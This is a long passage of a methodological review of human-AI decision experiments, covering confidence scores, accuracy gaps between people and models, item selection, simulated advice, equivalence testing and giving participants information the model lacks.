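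Zhang and colleagues followed this up with a small experiment on explanations. Nine new participants saw the model's prediction with a chart of how much each attribute had pushed it up or down, and the researchers compared them with the matching groups in the main experiment. The chart did not lead people to switch more when the model was more likely to be right, and it did not improve their accuracy. One plausible reason is that people have to work out the model's confidence from the chart by judging how far the bars on one side outweigh those on the other, whereas a confidence score shows it directly. But a comparison of nine people with nine has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.4 standard deviations, a very large effect for a display change, so the result supports little beyond the need for a proper study of such charts.

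### Why better calibration did not pay

Zhang and colleagues attribute the flat accuracy to error overlap, meaning that people and the model tended to be wrong on the same cases. When a low confidence score correctly indicates that the model may be wrong, a participant can keep her own answer, but this doesn't improve accuracy if her answer is no better.

The sampling scheme allows a rough estimate of what the warnings could have been worth. Suppose that people had been right 65% of the time in every confidence band, so that the model's hard cases were no harder for them than its easy ones. A participant who went by the confidence score alone should then keep her own answer in the lowest band, where the model is right 55% of the time, and follow it everywhere else (in the second band, it makes no difference). She would score

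(65 + 65 + 75 + 85 + 95) / 5 = 77%

This is two points better than default deference. If people's accuracy in the lowest band was 55% or less, which seems likely for the most ambiguous profiles, that gain disappears, and she can do no better with the scores alone than follow the model every time. To do better, she would have to recognise individual cases in which she was right and the model wrong, and she can't identify those cases from the score.

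*Who Should I Trust* (2023) makes this a general objection to displaying only the model's confidence, since a model with a low chance of being right may still be more likely to be right than the person. It is sensible to compare the two chances, but participants in the income experiment saw only the model's.

The scores could also have helped by making people switch more when the model was nearly certain. Suppose they raised switching by 30 percentage points in the top band, where the model was right 95% of the time, and people alone were right 80% of the time. By the switching identity, accuracy in that band would rise by 0.3 × (95 − 80) = 4.5 points. Averaged over all five bands, the gain would be 0.9 points.

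An experiment of this size would probably have missed a modest gain in accuracy. With 36 people in each group, a study has 80% *power* (an 80% chance of detecting a real effect) only if the effect is at least about 0.67 standard deviations. Chance alone gives individual scores on 40 yes/no cases a standard deviation of about seven percentage points, so the smallest difference the study could reliably detect was nearly five points. Error overlap is a believable explanation for the missing improvement, but there may have been a small improvement that the study didn't detect.

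### Reading the null result on knowledge

The same limit applies to the knowledge advantage. With these group sizes, an F of 0.07 corresponds to a difference in switching of about 0.06 standard deviations, with a 95% interval that extends to between 0.4 and 0.5 standard deviations in either direction. If individual switch rates had a standard deviation of 20 points (an invented figure), a notice that cut switching by eight points would be near the edge of that interval. The data fit a much smaller effect better but do not quite rule out a cut of that size. For a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations, the experiment had only about a one-in-four chance of a significant result. An 80% chance would have required around 175 people in each group.

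A larger sample would not have fixed this manipulation, because the withheld attribute was of so little use. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) propose a check that researchers can run before recruiting anyone. Researchers calculate how well a *rational agent*, an idealised participant who makes the best possible use of everything on the screen, would score with and without the information under study. Hullman, Kale and Hartline argue that an experiment on how well people use a piece of information needs at least enough statistical power to tell those two scores apart.

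The accuracies of the two models allow a rough version of this check. Someone who knew exactly how to combine marital status with the other attributes would gain about one percentage point on ordinary cases, or less than half a case in 40 trials. With 40 random cases per agent, an experiment would need more than 500 agents in each group to distinguish 84% accuracy from 83%. Marital status may have helped somewhat more in the experiment itself, since the sampling favoured uncertain cases in which one extra fact could change the answer. But the gain would have to be several times larger to be detectable with 36 real people, whose judgments are far from ideal.

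Switching depends on more than the attribute's actual value. People could have overestimated that value, and a notice that the model was missing something might have made them warier in general. The experiment found no large effect of that kind, which is some evidence against one. But the result also fits a simpler explanation, that participants looked at the reference column and the model's seven attributes and reasonably concluded that the model wasn't missing much.

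The overall switch rate is also a poor measure of whether participants used their private knowledge. Marital status can support or contradict the model's answer, and a participant who used it well would switch to that answer more often in the first case and less often in the second. Her overall rate might not change. Zhang and colleagues' null result is therefore weak evidence about whether people can use a knowledge advantage, though it does rule out a large general drop in deference when people learn that the model lacks one minor attribute. A fair test would need an attribute whose absence makes the model much less accurate, but the experiment is still a useful example of how to set up such a test.

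### Was a 10-point gap comparable?

Bansal and colleagues credit Zhang and colleagues with noticing the problem in the fake-review studies, but object to the design's 10-point accuracy gap, which they call "borderline 'comparable' at best". They add that even the best assisted group, at 73%, was slightly less accurate than the model alone.

The objection is fair if "comparable" means that people gain little by following the model blindly. Default deference was worth 10 points in this experiment, much less than the 36 points in Lai and Tan's study, but participants would still have scored higher by adopting it than they did by deciding for themselves. The objection matters less for the finding about confidence scores, because that finding depends on when people switched. A gap in average accuracy cannot by itself explain why people switched more in high-confidence cases only when they could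 see the scores.

Two things could explain why nobody beat the model. People's errors may have overlapped with the model's, or the model may have been too far ahead in accuracy. These explanations are connected, since a more accurate model leaves fewer errors for anyone to catch, but they call for different remedies. A researcher can address the accuracy gap by bringing the averages closer together, and the overlap by looking for cases or participants with different strengths from the model's.

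Papantonis and Belle (2023), in *Why not both?*, reworked the income task and got people to outperform the model. They raised the threshold to $100,000 to account for inflation since 1994, and kept the model's accuracy at 75% by sampling cases as Zhang and colleagues had. They also selected cases by people's confidence as well as the model's. In a quarter of the cases, people tended to be confident and the model's confidence was low, and in another quarter the reverse was true. Each of the 112 participants completed 12 practice trials with feedback and 16 test trials.

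In their pilot with 15 people, unassisted accuracy was 65.6%, almost exactly Zhang and colleagues' figure, though the interval ran from 54.2% to 76.4%. Unassisted accuracy was higher in the main study, and it was statistically indistinguishable from the model's 75% in all four conditions. Participants who saw the prediction with its confidence score were significantly more accurate than both the model and their own first answers. Those who saw only the prediction did not beat the model. Participants who saw either of two more detailed displays, one of which included explanations, beat the model but did not significantly improve on their own first answers, which had been better to begin with.

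The improvement came mainly when participants were unsure and the model was confident. When participants were confident and the model was not, its advice made almost no difference to their accuracy. Participants responded sensibly in both situations, but this pattern depends on having cases that are much easier for either the person or the model than for the other.

Complementary performance is therefore possible on this task, with crowdworkers and no aid more complex than a confidence score. However, Papantonis and Belle's participants started with accuracy closer to the model's, and they worked on cases chosen so that those hard for people differed from those hard for the model. The result fits Bansal and colleagues' objection and Zhang and colleagues' explanation equally well.

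## Ways to make people and the model perform comparably

If the model is too much more accurate than people, an experimenter can change the items, the people or the model. Any of these changes can bring their average accuracies together, but each also affects something else about the experiment, such as how often the model's advice is wrong or what participants can learn about that advice.

### Choosing items after a pilot

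Researchers can match the model's accuracy to people's by choosing the questions, without changing the model or the people. They first run a pilot in which people answer without advice. Then they run the model on a large pool of items with known answers and pick a study set with enough items that the model got wrong to lower its accuracy to the human level. For the model to score 84% on 50 items, the set needs 42 items that it gets right and eight that it gets wrong.

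Bansal and colleagues made people and the model perform comparably on two of their three tasks. Participants judged whether a beer review or an Amazon book review was mostly positive or mostly negative. The model was RoBERTa, a language model they had trained further on each kind of review. In pilots with 50 crowdworkers per task, people averaged 87% accuracy on beer reviews and 85% on book reviews. The researchers then chose 50 reviews per task so that the model scored 84%. They left out reviews whose "correct" answer participants could reasonably dispute, and they balanced the model's false positives and false negatives.

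The third task used 20 logic questions from a preparation book for the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The model scored 65% on them, and people in the pilot averaged 67%.

The main study had about 100 participants per condition. One group worked alone. The other groups saw the model's answer and confidence score from the start, and most also saw an explanation. Some explanations covered only the model's answer, while others also gave the case for the runner-up answer. An "adaptive" version included the runner-up's case only when the model's confidence was low. The explanations were short written arguments for the LSAT and highlighted words or phrases for the reviews, chosen by an algorithm or one of the researchers.

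Every assisted group achieved complementary performance, meaning it was more accurate than both people alone and the model alone. On beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the model alone scored 84%, and people who saw the model's answers and confidence scored 89%. Showing people the same information raised accuracy by a relative 2.2% on book reviews and 20.1% on LSAT questions, compared with people alone.

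Adding explanations to the confidence scores did not detectably improve accuracy. Beer-review participants who saw explanations of the model's answers scored 88%, and the researcher's own explanations did no better than the algorithm's. On beer reviews and LSAT questions, explanations made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they accepted more of its advice either way. Accepting more advice would have looked like a success with Lai and Tan's 36-point gap between people's accuracy and the model's, but it hardly affects overall accuracy when the gap is 2 points.

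Book reviews were an exception, in that explaining the model's answer improved accuracy by 5% when the model was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people found its mistakes obvious and so learned to discount its advice. In a sample of written comments, 30% of book-review participants said they had mostly ignored the model, compared with 23% on beer reviews and 11% on the LSAT.

The two review tasks also show that matching average accuracy doesn't control whether the same items are hard for people and for the model. Their pilot baselines were two points apart and the model's accuracy was the same on both, yet advice helped much less on book reviews. Few book reviews were hard for people but easy for the model, so the advice could correct few mistakes.

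### What selection distorts

Choosing items by whether the model got them right changes how often its advice is wrong. Suppose a model is right on 95% of reviews in general (an invented figure). If it scores 84% on the study set, wrong advice is more than three times as common as in ordinary use, and participants who see the correct answers will learn to expect errors that often. In the face-matching experiments of *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, people's performance fell steeply whenever the AI's prediction was wrong, so average results also depend heavily on how many wrong predictions the experimenters include.

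Selection also makes the displayed confidence scores misleading. Suppose the same model is perfectly calibrated on ordinary reviews, and the researchers draw its right and wrong answers at random from two separate piles. The overall odds that it is right fall from 95:5, or 19 to 1, to 84:16, or 5.25 to 1. By Bayes' rule, the odds at every confidence level shrink by the same factor:

| Confidence on screen | Accuracy on ordinary reviews | Accuracy in the study set |
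| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 60% | 29% |
| 75% | 75% | 45% |
| 90% | 90% | 71% |
| 99% | 99% | 96% |

A participant who believed the confidence scores would trust the model too much, through no fault of her own. On a yes/no task, she should do the opposite of what the model recommends when its displayed confidence is 60%. Researchers can avoid this problem by selecting items on confidence alone, as Zhang and colleagues did, or by shrinking the displayed scores by the same factor.

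Bansal and colleagues calibrated their model's confidence scores on a separate set of reviews before the study. In the study set, the model was still right more often when its confidence was higher. In each set of 50 reviews, it was right on 24 of the 25 it was most confident about and on 18 of the other 25.

The human baseline can also change between the pilot and the main study. On beer reviews, it fell from 87% to 82%, so the model went from three points behind people to two points ahead. If individual scores varied as much in the pilot as they did later, this drop is more than three standard errors, too large to attribute to chance differences in who signed up. Selecting the items probably contributed, because items that are hard for the model tend to be hard for people too. For example, if people score 88% on reviews that the model gets right and 65% on reviews that it gets wrong, they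 average 87% on the ordinary mix and 84% on the selected one. The pilot figure is therefore useful only for choosing the items, and the comparison with the model needs a baseline from an unassisted group in the main study, which Bansal and colleagues included.

Selection gets harder as models improve, because there are fewer errors to choose from and a larger share of them are doubtful. If 1% of the answers in a dataset are mislabelled, a model that is right 99% of the time will appear about 98% accurate, and half of its apparent errors will be mistakes in the labels. Participants are right to accept the model's "wrong" advice on those items, so someone has to check every selected error by hand.

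### Raising human skill

Training brought participants closer to the model in the income-prediction experiment, but researchers can also recruit people who are already good at the task. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) had doctors diagnose synthetic patients from a list of symptoms, choosing among four conditions. The doctors were right 74% of the time without advice. For a second task, school science questions with two options, the researchers recruited people with at least an undergraduate degree, who scored 67%.

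A screening test is a cheaper way to raise the accuracy of the human group. Bansal and colleagues admitted only people who labelled at least four of six practice reviews correctly, and for the LSAT they required two right answers out of two. The unassisted group has to pass the same test, or its baseline will describe different people from those who get the AI's help. Excluding participants afterwards also raises the measured baseline. Srinivasan and Thomason sensibly discarded doctors who scored close to chance without advice, because those participants might have lied about their qualifications.

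Participants' skill may also change during the study. If they see the correct answer after every trial, they may keep improving, so a gap between them and the model that was small on average could have been large at the start. Researchers can check for this by plotting the unassisted group's accuracy over successive blocks of trials. Experts are also scarce, and Srinivasan and Thomason could recruit only 20 doctors per condition.

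### Using a weaker model

A researcher can choose a smaller model, train it less or give it fewer inputs. Withholding an input may barely close the accuracy gap, as with marital status in the income experiment. It also gives participants a knowledge advantage, so a study that withholds one only to match accuracy changes two things at once.

In their last experiment, Srinivasan and Thomason replaced simulated advice with answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. They tested whether it helped to show participants an argument for the model's answer when trust was low and an argument against it when trust was high. On these low- and high-trust trials, participants scored 58.4% without the arguments and 67.8% with them. Unaided people scored 67% on this task, so the arguments may have done little more than undo the harm of the advice. This comparison is rough because it compares selected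 trials with an overall average, but it shows why a study with a weak model still needs a human baseline.

A weaker model may also make cruder mistakes. People who catch those could still miss the errors of a stronger model, even if the two studies have the same accuracy gap.

### Degrading the stimulus

Researchers can make an image task harder by adding noise to the images. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) collected answers from people and neural-network image classifiers on 4,800 images distorted with four levels of noise. More noise lowered the accuracy of both. The researchers also varied how much they trained the classifiers on noisy images, which changed the model's accuracy without affecting the people's. An experimenter can combine these two adjustments to find a setting where people and the model have similar accuracy.

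The type of distortion also affects whether people or models lose more accuracy. In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), people tolerated more noise than three standard networks did before accuracy fell to 50%. *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance* (2017) found that blur reduced people's accuracy faster than noise did, while the opposite was true for the networks. An experimenter who needs to lower human accuracy more than the model's would therefore try blur first, but she would have to test this again with a newer model because both results are from 2017.

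Noisy images are especially useful because people and classifiers fail on different ones. Steyvers and colleagues estimated the correlation between a person's and a classifier's underlying scores at around 0.4, compared with around 0.7 for two people and 0.65 to 0.75 for two classifiers. Some images were easy for all six human judges but misclassified by at least four of the five classifiers, and other images showed the reverse pattern. However, nobody in this study received advice, because Steyvers and colleagues combined the answers statistically. By "complementarity" they mean that a person paired with a classifier does better than both two people and two classifiers. Their data show how much there is to gain from good choices, but not whether people would make them.

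Later researchers have shown the classifiers' answers to people. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) and *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) both describe an experiment that used these images at the two highest noise levels. Because the dataset includes real predictions from five classifiers, the experimenter did not have to invent advice.

Noise also removes the evidence that participants need to check the advice. At high noise levels, more of the opportunity to gain from combining people's answers with the model's comes from lucky guesses. Noise suits perception tasks better than reasoning tasks, because deleting words from a contract or symptoms from a patient's record may change the right answer as well as the difficulty.

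### Constructing advice with a set accuracy

Researchers can also generate the advice themselves instead of using a model. In most of their experiments, Srinivasan and Thomason drew a confidence score between 50% and 95% for each question, then made the advice correct with that probability. This produced a calibrated adviser with 71% accuracy. They also created an overconfident adviser, with 64% accuracy, by making the advice correct less often than its score implied. Both were within about four points of the laypeople's 67%, and the researchers didn't have to select questions to achieve this.

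This control lets researchers vary one property of the advice while accuracy stays the same. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Li and Steyvers (2025) varied how well an AI's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones. Their 110 participants watched three-second animations of coloured dots and judged which of four colours was the most common. They then saw the AI's answer and confidence score, made a final choice and learned the correct answer. Each participant did 100 trials with one of five assistants.

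The *AUC* measures separation. Here, it is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 means the scores don't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones, and an AUC of 1 means they separate the two perfectly.

| Assistant's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | People before advice | People after advice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
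| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% |

Participants averaged 55% before advice, 11 percentage points below most of the assistants. Li and Steyvers chose 66% accuracy for these assistants because it was high enough to be useful but not so high that people would follow them uncritically. Default deference would still have improved participants' average score, and it could fully account for a score of 66%, but not for scores of 73% or 78%, or for the differences between assistants with the same accuracy. Holding the model's accuracy constant therefore gave much of the control for default deference that a smaller gap between people and the model would have given.

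The most striking result is in the last row, where an assistant no more accurate than the participants raised their accuracy to 78%. A more accurate assistant with uninformative confidence scores raised it only to 67%. If the first assistant's errors fell at random, a participant who followed it whenever it was right and otherwise kept her first answer would have scored about 81%, so people used its advice very well. The exact percentages are uncertain because each assistant had only 21 to 23 participants, but the effect of better confidence scores was clear (p < .001).

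In a second experiment in *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) set the AI's accuracy at 50% and asked 200 participants to judge on each of 50 trials whether its answer was right. Participants would score 50% if they accepted every answer or rejected every answer. For one group, the AI's confidence scores were a reasonable guide to whether it was right. For the other groups, the scores were too high, too low or reversed (high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong).

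In the first three groups, accuracy rose from 55–62% over the first ten trials to 86–88% over the last ten. With reversed scores, it rose from 42% to 69%, and 44% of that group did not learn the pattern well enough to exceed 60% in the last 20 trials. Accepting every recommendation cannot explain any of this improvement. But the screen showed equal numbers of dots in every colour, so there was no right answer to see and no human baseline on the colour task. The experiment shows that people can learn to read a confidence score from feedback when they have no judgement of their own to weigh against it.

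The main weakness of constructed advice is that its errors are random. Srinivasan and Thomason point out that their assistant might contradict itself on two nearly identical problems, because chance decided each answer separately. Participants therefore can't learn what kinds of cases it gets wrong, which is one of the main things a regular user of a real model might learn. Random errors also usually overlap less with people's errors than a real model's do. If people are right 67% of the time and random advice is right 71% of the time, someone who always chose correctly between them would score about 90%. That score would probably be lower with a real model of the same accuracy. The wrong answers may also be implausible. In the diagnosis task, the simulated assistant picked at random among the wrong conditions, whereas a real model would more often pick one that fits the symptoms.

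Simulated AI is still common. Raees and Papangelis found it in seven of the 22 studies they reviewed, and they doubt that people behave the same way with it as with real AI.

### Matching the model to each participant

Even when people and the model are equally accurate on average, an individual can be much more or less accurate than the model. Experimenters who construct the advice themselves can match its accuracy to each participant's, provided they first measure how well the participant does without advice. Participants in *Interacting with fallible AI* categorised a set of images alone and later categorised the same images with mock-up AI advice. The researchers used the first session to account for individual differences in their analysis. With the same design, an experimenter could give someone who scored 60% alone an adviser that is right 60% of the time.

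A short first session is a poor basis for matching the model's accuracy to each person's. Suppose people average 70% and their true skill has a standard deviation of seven points. On 20 yes/no items, chance alone adds a standard deviation of about ten points, so someone who scores ten points above average is probably only about three points above it in skill. Matching on the raw score would give that person a model more accurate than they are. The experimenter should use more items or move each estimate towards the group average. Individual matching also gives skilled and unskilled people different models, so the study can't compare how they respond to the same one.

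Another design makes the AI's advice depend on the participant's answer. In *The Social Intelligence Reliance Halo* (Mizrak, Ozer Kirgiz and Demirel, 2026), an AI recommended whichever of two options the participant had not chosen. This makes every trial a disagreement, which is efficient for studying switching. But the AI's accuracy is then 100% minus the participant's, so more accurate participants get worse advice. A person who is right on four of six trials gets an adviser that is right on two.

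The 462 participants saw either a neutral message or a sympathetic one that acknowledged their perspective and called their first answer understandable. The sympathetic message raised the odds of switching by 51% when the participant was right and by 80% when the participant was wrong, but the difference between these effects was not significant. Mizrak and colleagues warn against treating this as a test of whether people can detect bad advice. The AI was right exactly when the participant was wrong, and people who are wrong may be less confident and therefore more willing to switch.

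### Showing that the baselines are close

With a small sample, a test can easily find no significant difference between two baselines that are far apart, yet many researchers would take that result to mean the baselines are comparable. In Papantonis and Belle's 15-person pilot, the average was more than nine points below the model's, but the difference would not have been significant.

An *equivalence test* presumes that the accuracy gap between people and the model is too large unless the data show otherwise. The researchers first state a margin, the largest gap they will call comparable, which they can derive from the switching identity. If the model is five points more accurate than people, a display that raises the rate of blind switching in disagreements by 30 percentage points adds only 1.5 points of accuracy. That is tolerable if the researchers are looking for improvements of four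 or five points. They then calculate a 90% confidence interval for the gap and claim comparability only if the whole interval lies within the margin. This is equivalent to two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against a gap that is too large in the model's favour and one against a gap that is too large in people's favour.

The beer-review figures make a good example. About 100 unassisted people averaged 82% with a standard deviation of 9 points, so the standard error is 9/√100 = 0.9 points. The model's 84% has no sampling error, as long as the claim is only about these 50 reviews. The gap is 2 points, and its 90% interval is

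2 ± 1.66 × 0.9, or about 0.5 to 3.5 points

The baselines are comparable with a margin of five points but not three. The interval also excludes zero, so the model would be significantly better on an ordinary test, but the margin result is more useful to a designer. With the pilot's figures (87%, 50 people and the same assumed spread), the interval runs from −5.1 to −0.9, so the baselines narrowly fail the five-point test.

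The result doesn't carry over to other reviews. If the researchers had drawn 50 reviews at random from a pool on which the model scored 84%, its accuracy would have varied by about five percentage points from one draw to the next. Changing the items therefore requires measuring both baselines again.

Individual accuracy also varied widely around the average, with a standard deviation of 9 points. With 50 trials each, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of up to about 5 points. Subtracting the variances leaves a standard deviation of roughly 7 points for real differences in skill. If skill is normally distributed, about one participant in eight was at least ten points worse than the model, and nearly two in five were better than it. Deferring to the model by default would have helped the first group and hurt the second. If a study reports only averages, readers cannot tell whether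 assisted participants made good choices or the weakest ones just followed the model. Researchers should publish the distribution of individual baselines and, where participants give a first answer, check whether the main result holds for people close to the model's level.

### When the model outperforms most participants

The similar accuracy of people and the model on LSAT questions in 2021 would be hard to repeat, because current language models would do far better than crowdworkers on the same questions. The recent experiments above mostly avoid this problem by not using strong models. Li and Steyvers generated their advice, the image-concern experiment used existing classifiers on very noisy pictures, and Srinivasan and Thomason combined simulated advice with one small language model.

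Srinivasan and Thomason also hand-picked 39 challenging, jargon-free science questions from a dataset of more than 7,000, and they reduced the four options to the right answer and the most plausible wrong one. Participants who can't answer nearly everything correctly alone have a reason to consult the advice, but making questions hard for people doesn't close a gap with a strong model. Researchers who study oversight sometimes instead screen benchmarks for questions that a strong model gets wrong.

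Another option is to combine the two sets of answers by formula, without showing people any advice. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* adapts the method of Steyvers and colleagues to language models, weighting each side's answer by its confidence. An experimenter can use this kind of calculation to check whether people still add anything to a stronger model before paying for a study of how they use its advice. If a good formula gains nothing from the human answers, participants who have only those answers to contribute are unlikely to do better.

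## Giving participants knowledge the model lacks, and telling them so

People can improve on a more accurate model if they have relevant information that it lacks. A loan officer, for example, may have heard that a borrower's employer is about to close, while the model uses only last year's income. Crowdworkers have no inside knowledge of an experiment's cases, so researchers usually create this advantage by withholding part of each case from the model, as in the income experiment.

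Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration*, call it *information asymmetry* when people have information the model lacks. They distinguish this from *capability asymmetry*, in which both have the same information but one makes better use of it. Researchers can create information asymmetry by adding or removing a column of data, and can assign it at random. Creating capability asymmetry takes training or recruitment, so most of the experiments below manipulate information.

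### Having information, being told and thinking it useful

Suppose researchers leave home ownership out of a loan model's inputs, show it to participants, and tell them the model doesn't have it. If participants then follow the model less, they may be using home ownership to correct its predictions, or they may just be warier of a model they know is missing something. Their beliefs about the feature also matter, because someone who thinks home ownership is irrelevant will ignore it, and someone who overrates it will overrule good advice.

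A participant who has the information but doesn't know that the model lacks it may reasonably assume that the model has already taken it into account. The marital-status condition in the income experiment changed both the model's inputs and the notice to participants, so its null result doesn't show what either change would have done alone.

A 2×2 design separates having the information from being told about it. Everyone gets advice from the same model, which doesn't use home ownership:

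| | Told nothing about the model's inputs | Told that the model lacks home ownership |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Doesn't see home ownership | A | B |
| Sees home ownership | C | D |

Comparing C with A measures the effect of having the information when nobody mentions the model's gap. Comparing D with C measures the effect of the notice on people who can act on it. People in B learn of the gap but can't fill it, so any difference between B and A reflects general wariness. If the notice cuts switching by 8 points from A to B and by 10 points from C to D, only 2 of those 10 points depend on having the information.

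That last comparison is a difference between two differences. With equal groups, its standard error is twice that of a main effect, so detecting an effect of the same size takes four times as many people. An effect of 0.3 standard deviations requires about 350 people per cell, or 1,400 in all. Researchers who only want to know whether a notice helps informed people can run C and D alone.

Participants who see home ownership may also be more accurate without advice, which would make the accuracy gap smaller in C and D than in A and B. Each row therefore needs its own unassisted group. As with marital status, researchers should also count switches separately according to whether home ownership supports or contradicts the model's answer.

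Cell B involves no deception as long as the notice describes only the model. But the notice in cell D also implies that participants know more than the model. Matching this in B would mean telling participants they have information they don't, and they would realize this was false because the screen has no home-ownership column.

A false notice would work if researchers varied the model instead of what participants see. They could show everyone the home ownership data, give some people a model that already uses it, and tell them that the model doesn't. These participants couldn't detect the deception, and they might lose bonus money by acting on it. An ethics board might allow this with a debriefing afterwards, but people who learn that one notice was false have reason to doubt notices in later studies.

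An honest substitute is to show participants a feature that the model lacks but that would add almost nothing to its output. The researchers tell participants that the model doesn't have it, but don't claim that the feature is useful. If participants still follow the model less, they are responding to the feeling of an advantage.

Neither factor in the 2×2 design controls how useful participants think the feature is. Researchers can measure this belief by asking participants about it, preferably after the task, because asking beforehand draws attention to the feature. Researchers can also vary the belief without deception by telling half of the informed participants how much the feature improves predictions.

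### Checking that the feature is worth having

Researchers can estimate a feature's value before recruiting anyone. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, define it with a rational agent, the idealised participant from Hullman and colleagues' check. Let R(X) be the agent's average score when it sees only X. The value of a feature V to someone who already has the model's output D is

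value = R(D and V) − R(D)

To estimate how much a good user could gain from the withheld feature, researchers need past cases with the model's output, the feature and the true answer. They train one predictor on the output alone and a second on the output and the feature together. They then use each predictor to make decisions on cases that neither was trained on, and score those decisions. The estimate is the second predictor's score minus the first's. If it is close to zero, the feature either has little to do with the answer or adds little to what the output already conveys.

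Researchers should try more than one kind of predictor, because a crude one can miss value that depends on how the feature combines with others. Participants usually see the model's inputs as well as its output, and those inputs may already supply what the feature seems to add. It is therefore worth repeating the check with those inputs included in both predictors, the one with the feature and the one without it. The test cases should resemble the study's, since a feature's value depends on the mix of cases.

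Home ownership can look useful on its own and still fail this check. In the invented example below, the model uses only income, so it predicts that high earners will repay and low earners will default.

| Borrowers | Number | Repaid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| High income, owns a home | 450 | 360 (80%) |
| High income, no home | 50 | 40 (80%) |
| Low income, owns a home | 50 | 30 (60%) |
| Low income, no home | 450 | 120 (27%) |

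Of the 1,000 borrowers, 550 repaid, so someone with no information would say "yes" every time and score 55%. Someone who knew only which borrowers owned homes would say "yes" to owners and "no" to everyone else, and would score 73%, almost as high as the model's 75%. But adding home ownership to the model's output raises the score only to 76%, because it changes the best answer for just the 50 low earners who own homes. Home ownership predicts repayment mostly because owners tend to have high incomes, which the model already takes into account.

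A participant who doesn't realise this may *double-count*, treating home ownership as new evidence when the model's answer already reflects most of it. If she overrules the model whenever home ownership suggests a different answer, she gains on the low earners who own homes but loses more on the high earners who don't. She scores 73%, two points below default deference.

Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables*, found a similar case in real house prices. They removed three features from a linear model because each predicted prices well on its own: the rating of a house's materials and finish, the number of full bathrooms and the type of heating. The model's accuracy (presumably the share of price variation it explained) fell from 80.63% to 69.77%.

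Restoring the materials rating added 6.23 points, and restoring the number of bathrooms added another 4.64. Apart from rounding, these two gains account for the whole 10.86-point difference, so heating, which added only 0.80 points, seems to add practically nothing once the model has the other two features. Researchers who plan to withhold several features should therefore check their combined value as well as the value of each one.

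### Telling people what the model cannot see

Holstein and colleagues then tested whether it helps to tell people what a model is missing. Their 664 American participants predicted the prices of 24 houses in an unnamed town (Ames, Iowa) with advice from the model that lacked the three features. All participants saw eight features of each house, including those three. They learned the true price of each of the first 12 houses after predicting it, and got no feedback on the last 12.

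One group received no notice that the model lacked three features. A second group was told at the start which three they were. A third group got the same notice and also saw the three features highlighted for every house, with a message that they "may want to take this into consideration". All three groups had the information itself, so the comparison is between cells C and D of the 2×2 design. The message also hinted that the features were useful, so the comparison doesn't purely test the effect of being told.

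The researchers chose the houses so that the missing features raised the full model's prediction for half of them and lowered it for the other half. Without this step, participants could have beaten the model by always guessing higher, or always lower, without using those features.

Participants in every group were more accurate than the model, by an average of $17,841 per house. The advantage was $17,466 without a notice, $15,560 with the initial notice and $20,226 with both the initial notice and highlighting, but neither addition changed accuracy significantly. Nobody made predictions without the model, so the experiment can't show complementary performance. People with the three extra features might have beaten this weakened model on their own.

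The constant highlighting did change how people reached their answers. Holstein and colleagues modelled each participant's prediction as a combination of the model's prediction and the three missing features. The unexplained variation was almost half as large with the highlighting, and the whole reduction came from participants with more experience browsing houses online. Without constant reminders, some of these people seem to have dismissed the model. One said its predictions did not help "at all, especially since they were missing information".

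Participants probably learned little from the notices, because most worked out which features mattered even without one. Some in the group without a notice described using the materials rating to correct the model. Across all groups, 62% said they had considered the number of bathrooms, 51% the materials rating and only 4% the heating. Participants saw eight features on the screen and had 12 rounds of feedback, so they could discover the model's weak points themselves. A child-welfare call screener, who may face hundreds of data fields and wait months for an outcome, has much less chance of doing so.

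The initial notice appeared to make less experienced participants slightly less accurate. Holstein and colleagues suggest that it made them distrust the model without showing them how to correct it. I give this result little weight. The estimate is about twice its standard error, and the analysis adjusts for differences between houses but not between people, although each person made 12 predictions. One person's errors tend to be similar, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

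Holstein and colleagues also looked for double-counting of the heating type and didn't find it. But 10 of the 12 training houses had the same heating, so participants had little occasion to make the mistake. A better test would use a redundant feature that varies from case to case.

### Averaging when you should be adding

Telling people about the model's inputs worked better in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, by Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong. Participants predicted demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help, and sometimes had valuable information that the algorithm lacked. The researchers suspected that people use *naive advice weighting*, meaning that they take a weighted average of their own prediction and the algorithm's, and keep the weights the same whether or not they have extra information.

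Suppose an algorithm predicts sales of 100 units, and the participant knows about a promotion that will add 40. She underestimates ordinary demand by 10, so she predicts 130. If she averages the two predictions, she answers 115, when the best answer is 140. On a day with no promotion, she predicts 90 and answers 95, when she should have kept the algorithm's 100. She relies on the algorithm too much when she has useful information and too little when she doesn't.

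In general, let z be the true effect of the private information and e her error about everything else. If the algorithm is right about everything it can see and she puts a weight w on her own prediction, her final error is

w × e − (1 − w) × z

No fixed weight solves both problems, because a larger w includes more of her own error and a smaller w discards more of what only she knows. She should instead start from the algorithm's prediction and add the effect of the promotion.

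In the first experiment, participants tended towards constant weighting, which increased prediction error by 20% to 61%. In the second, showing participants which features the algorithm used reduced error by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it worked. In the third, encouraging participants to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information reduced error by 34%.

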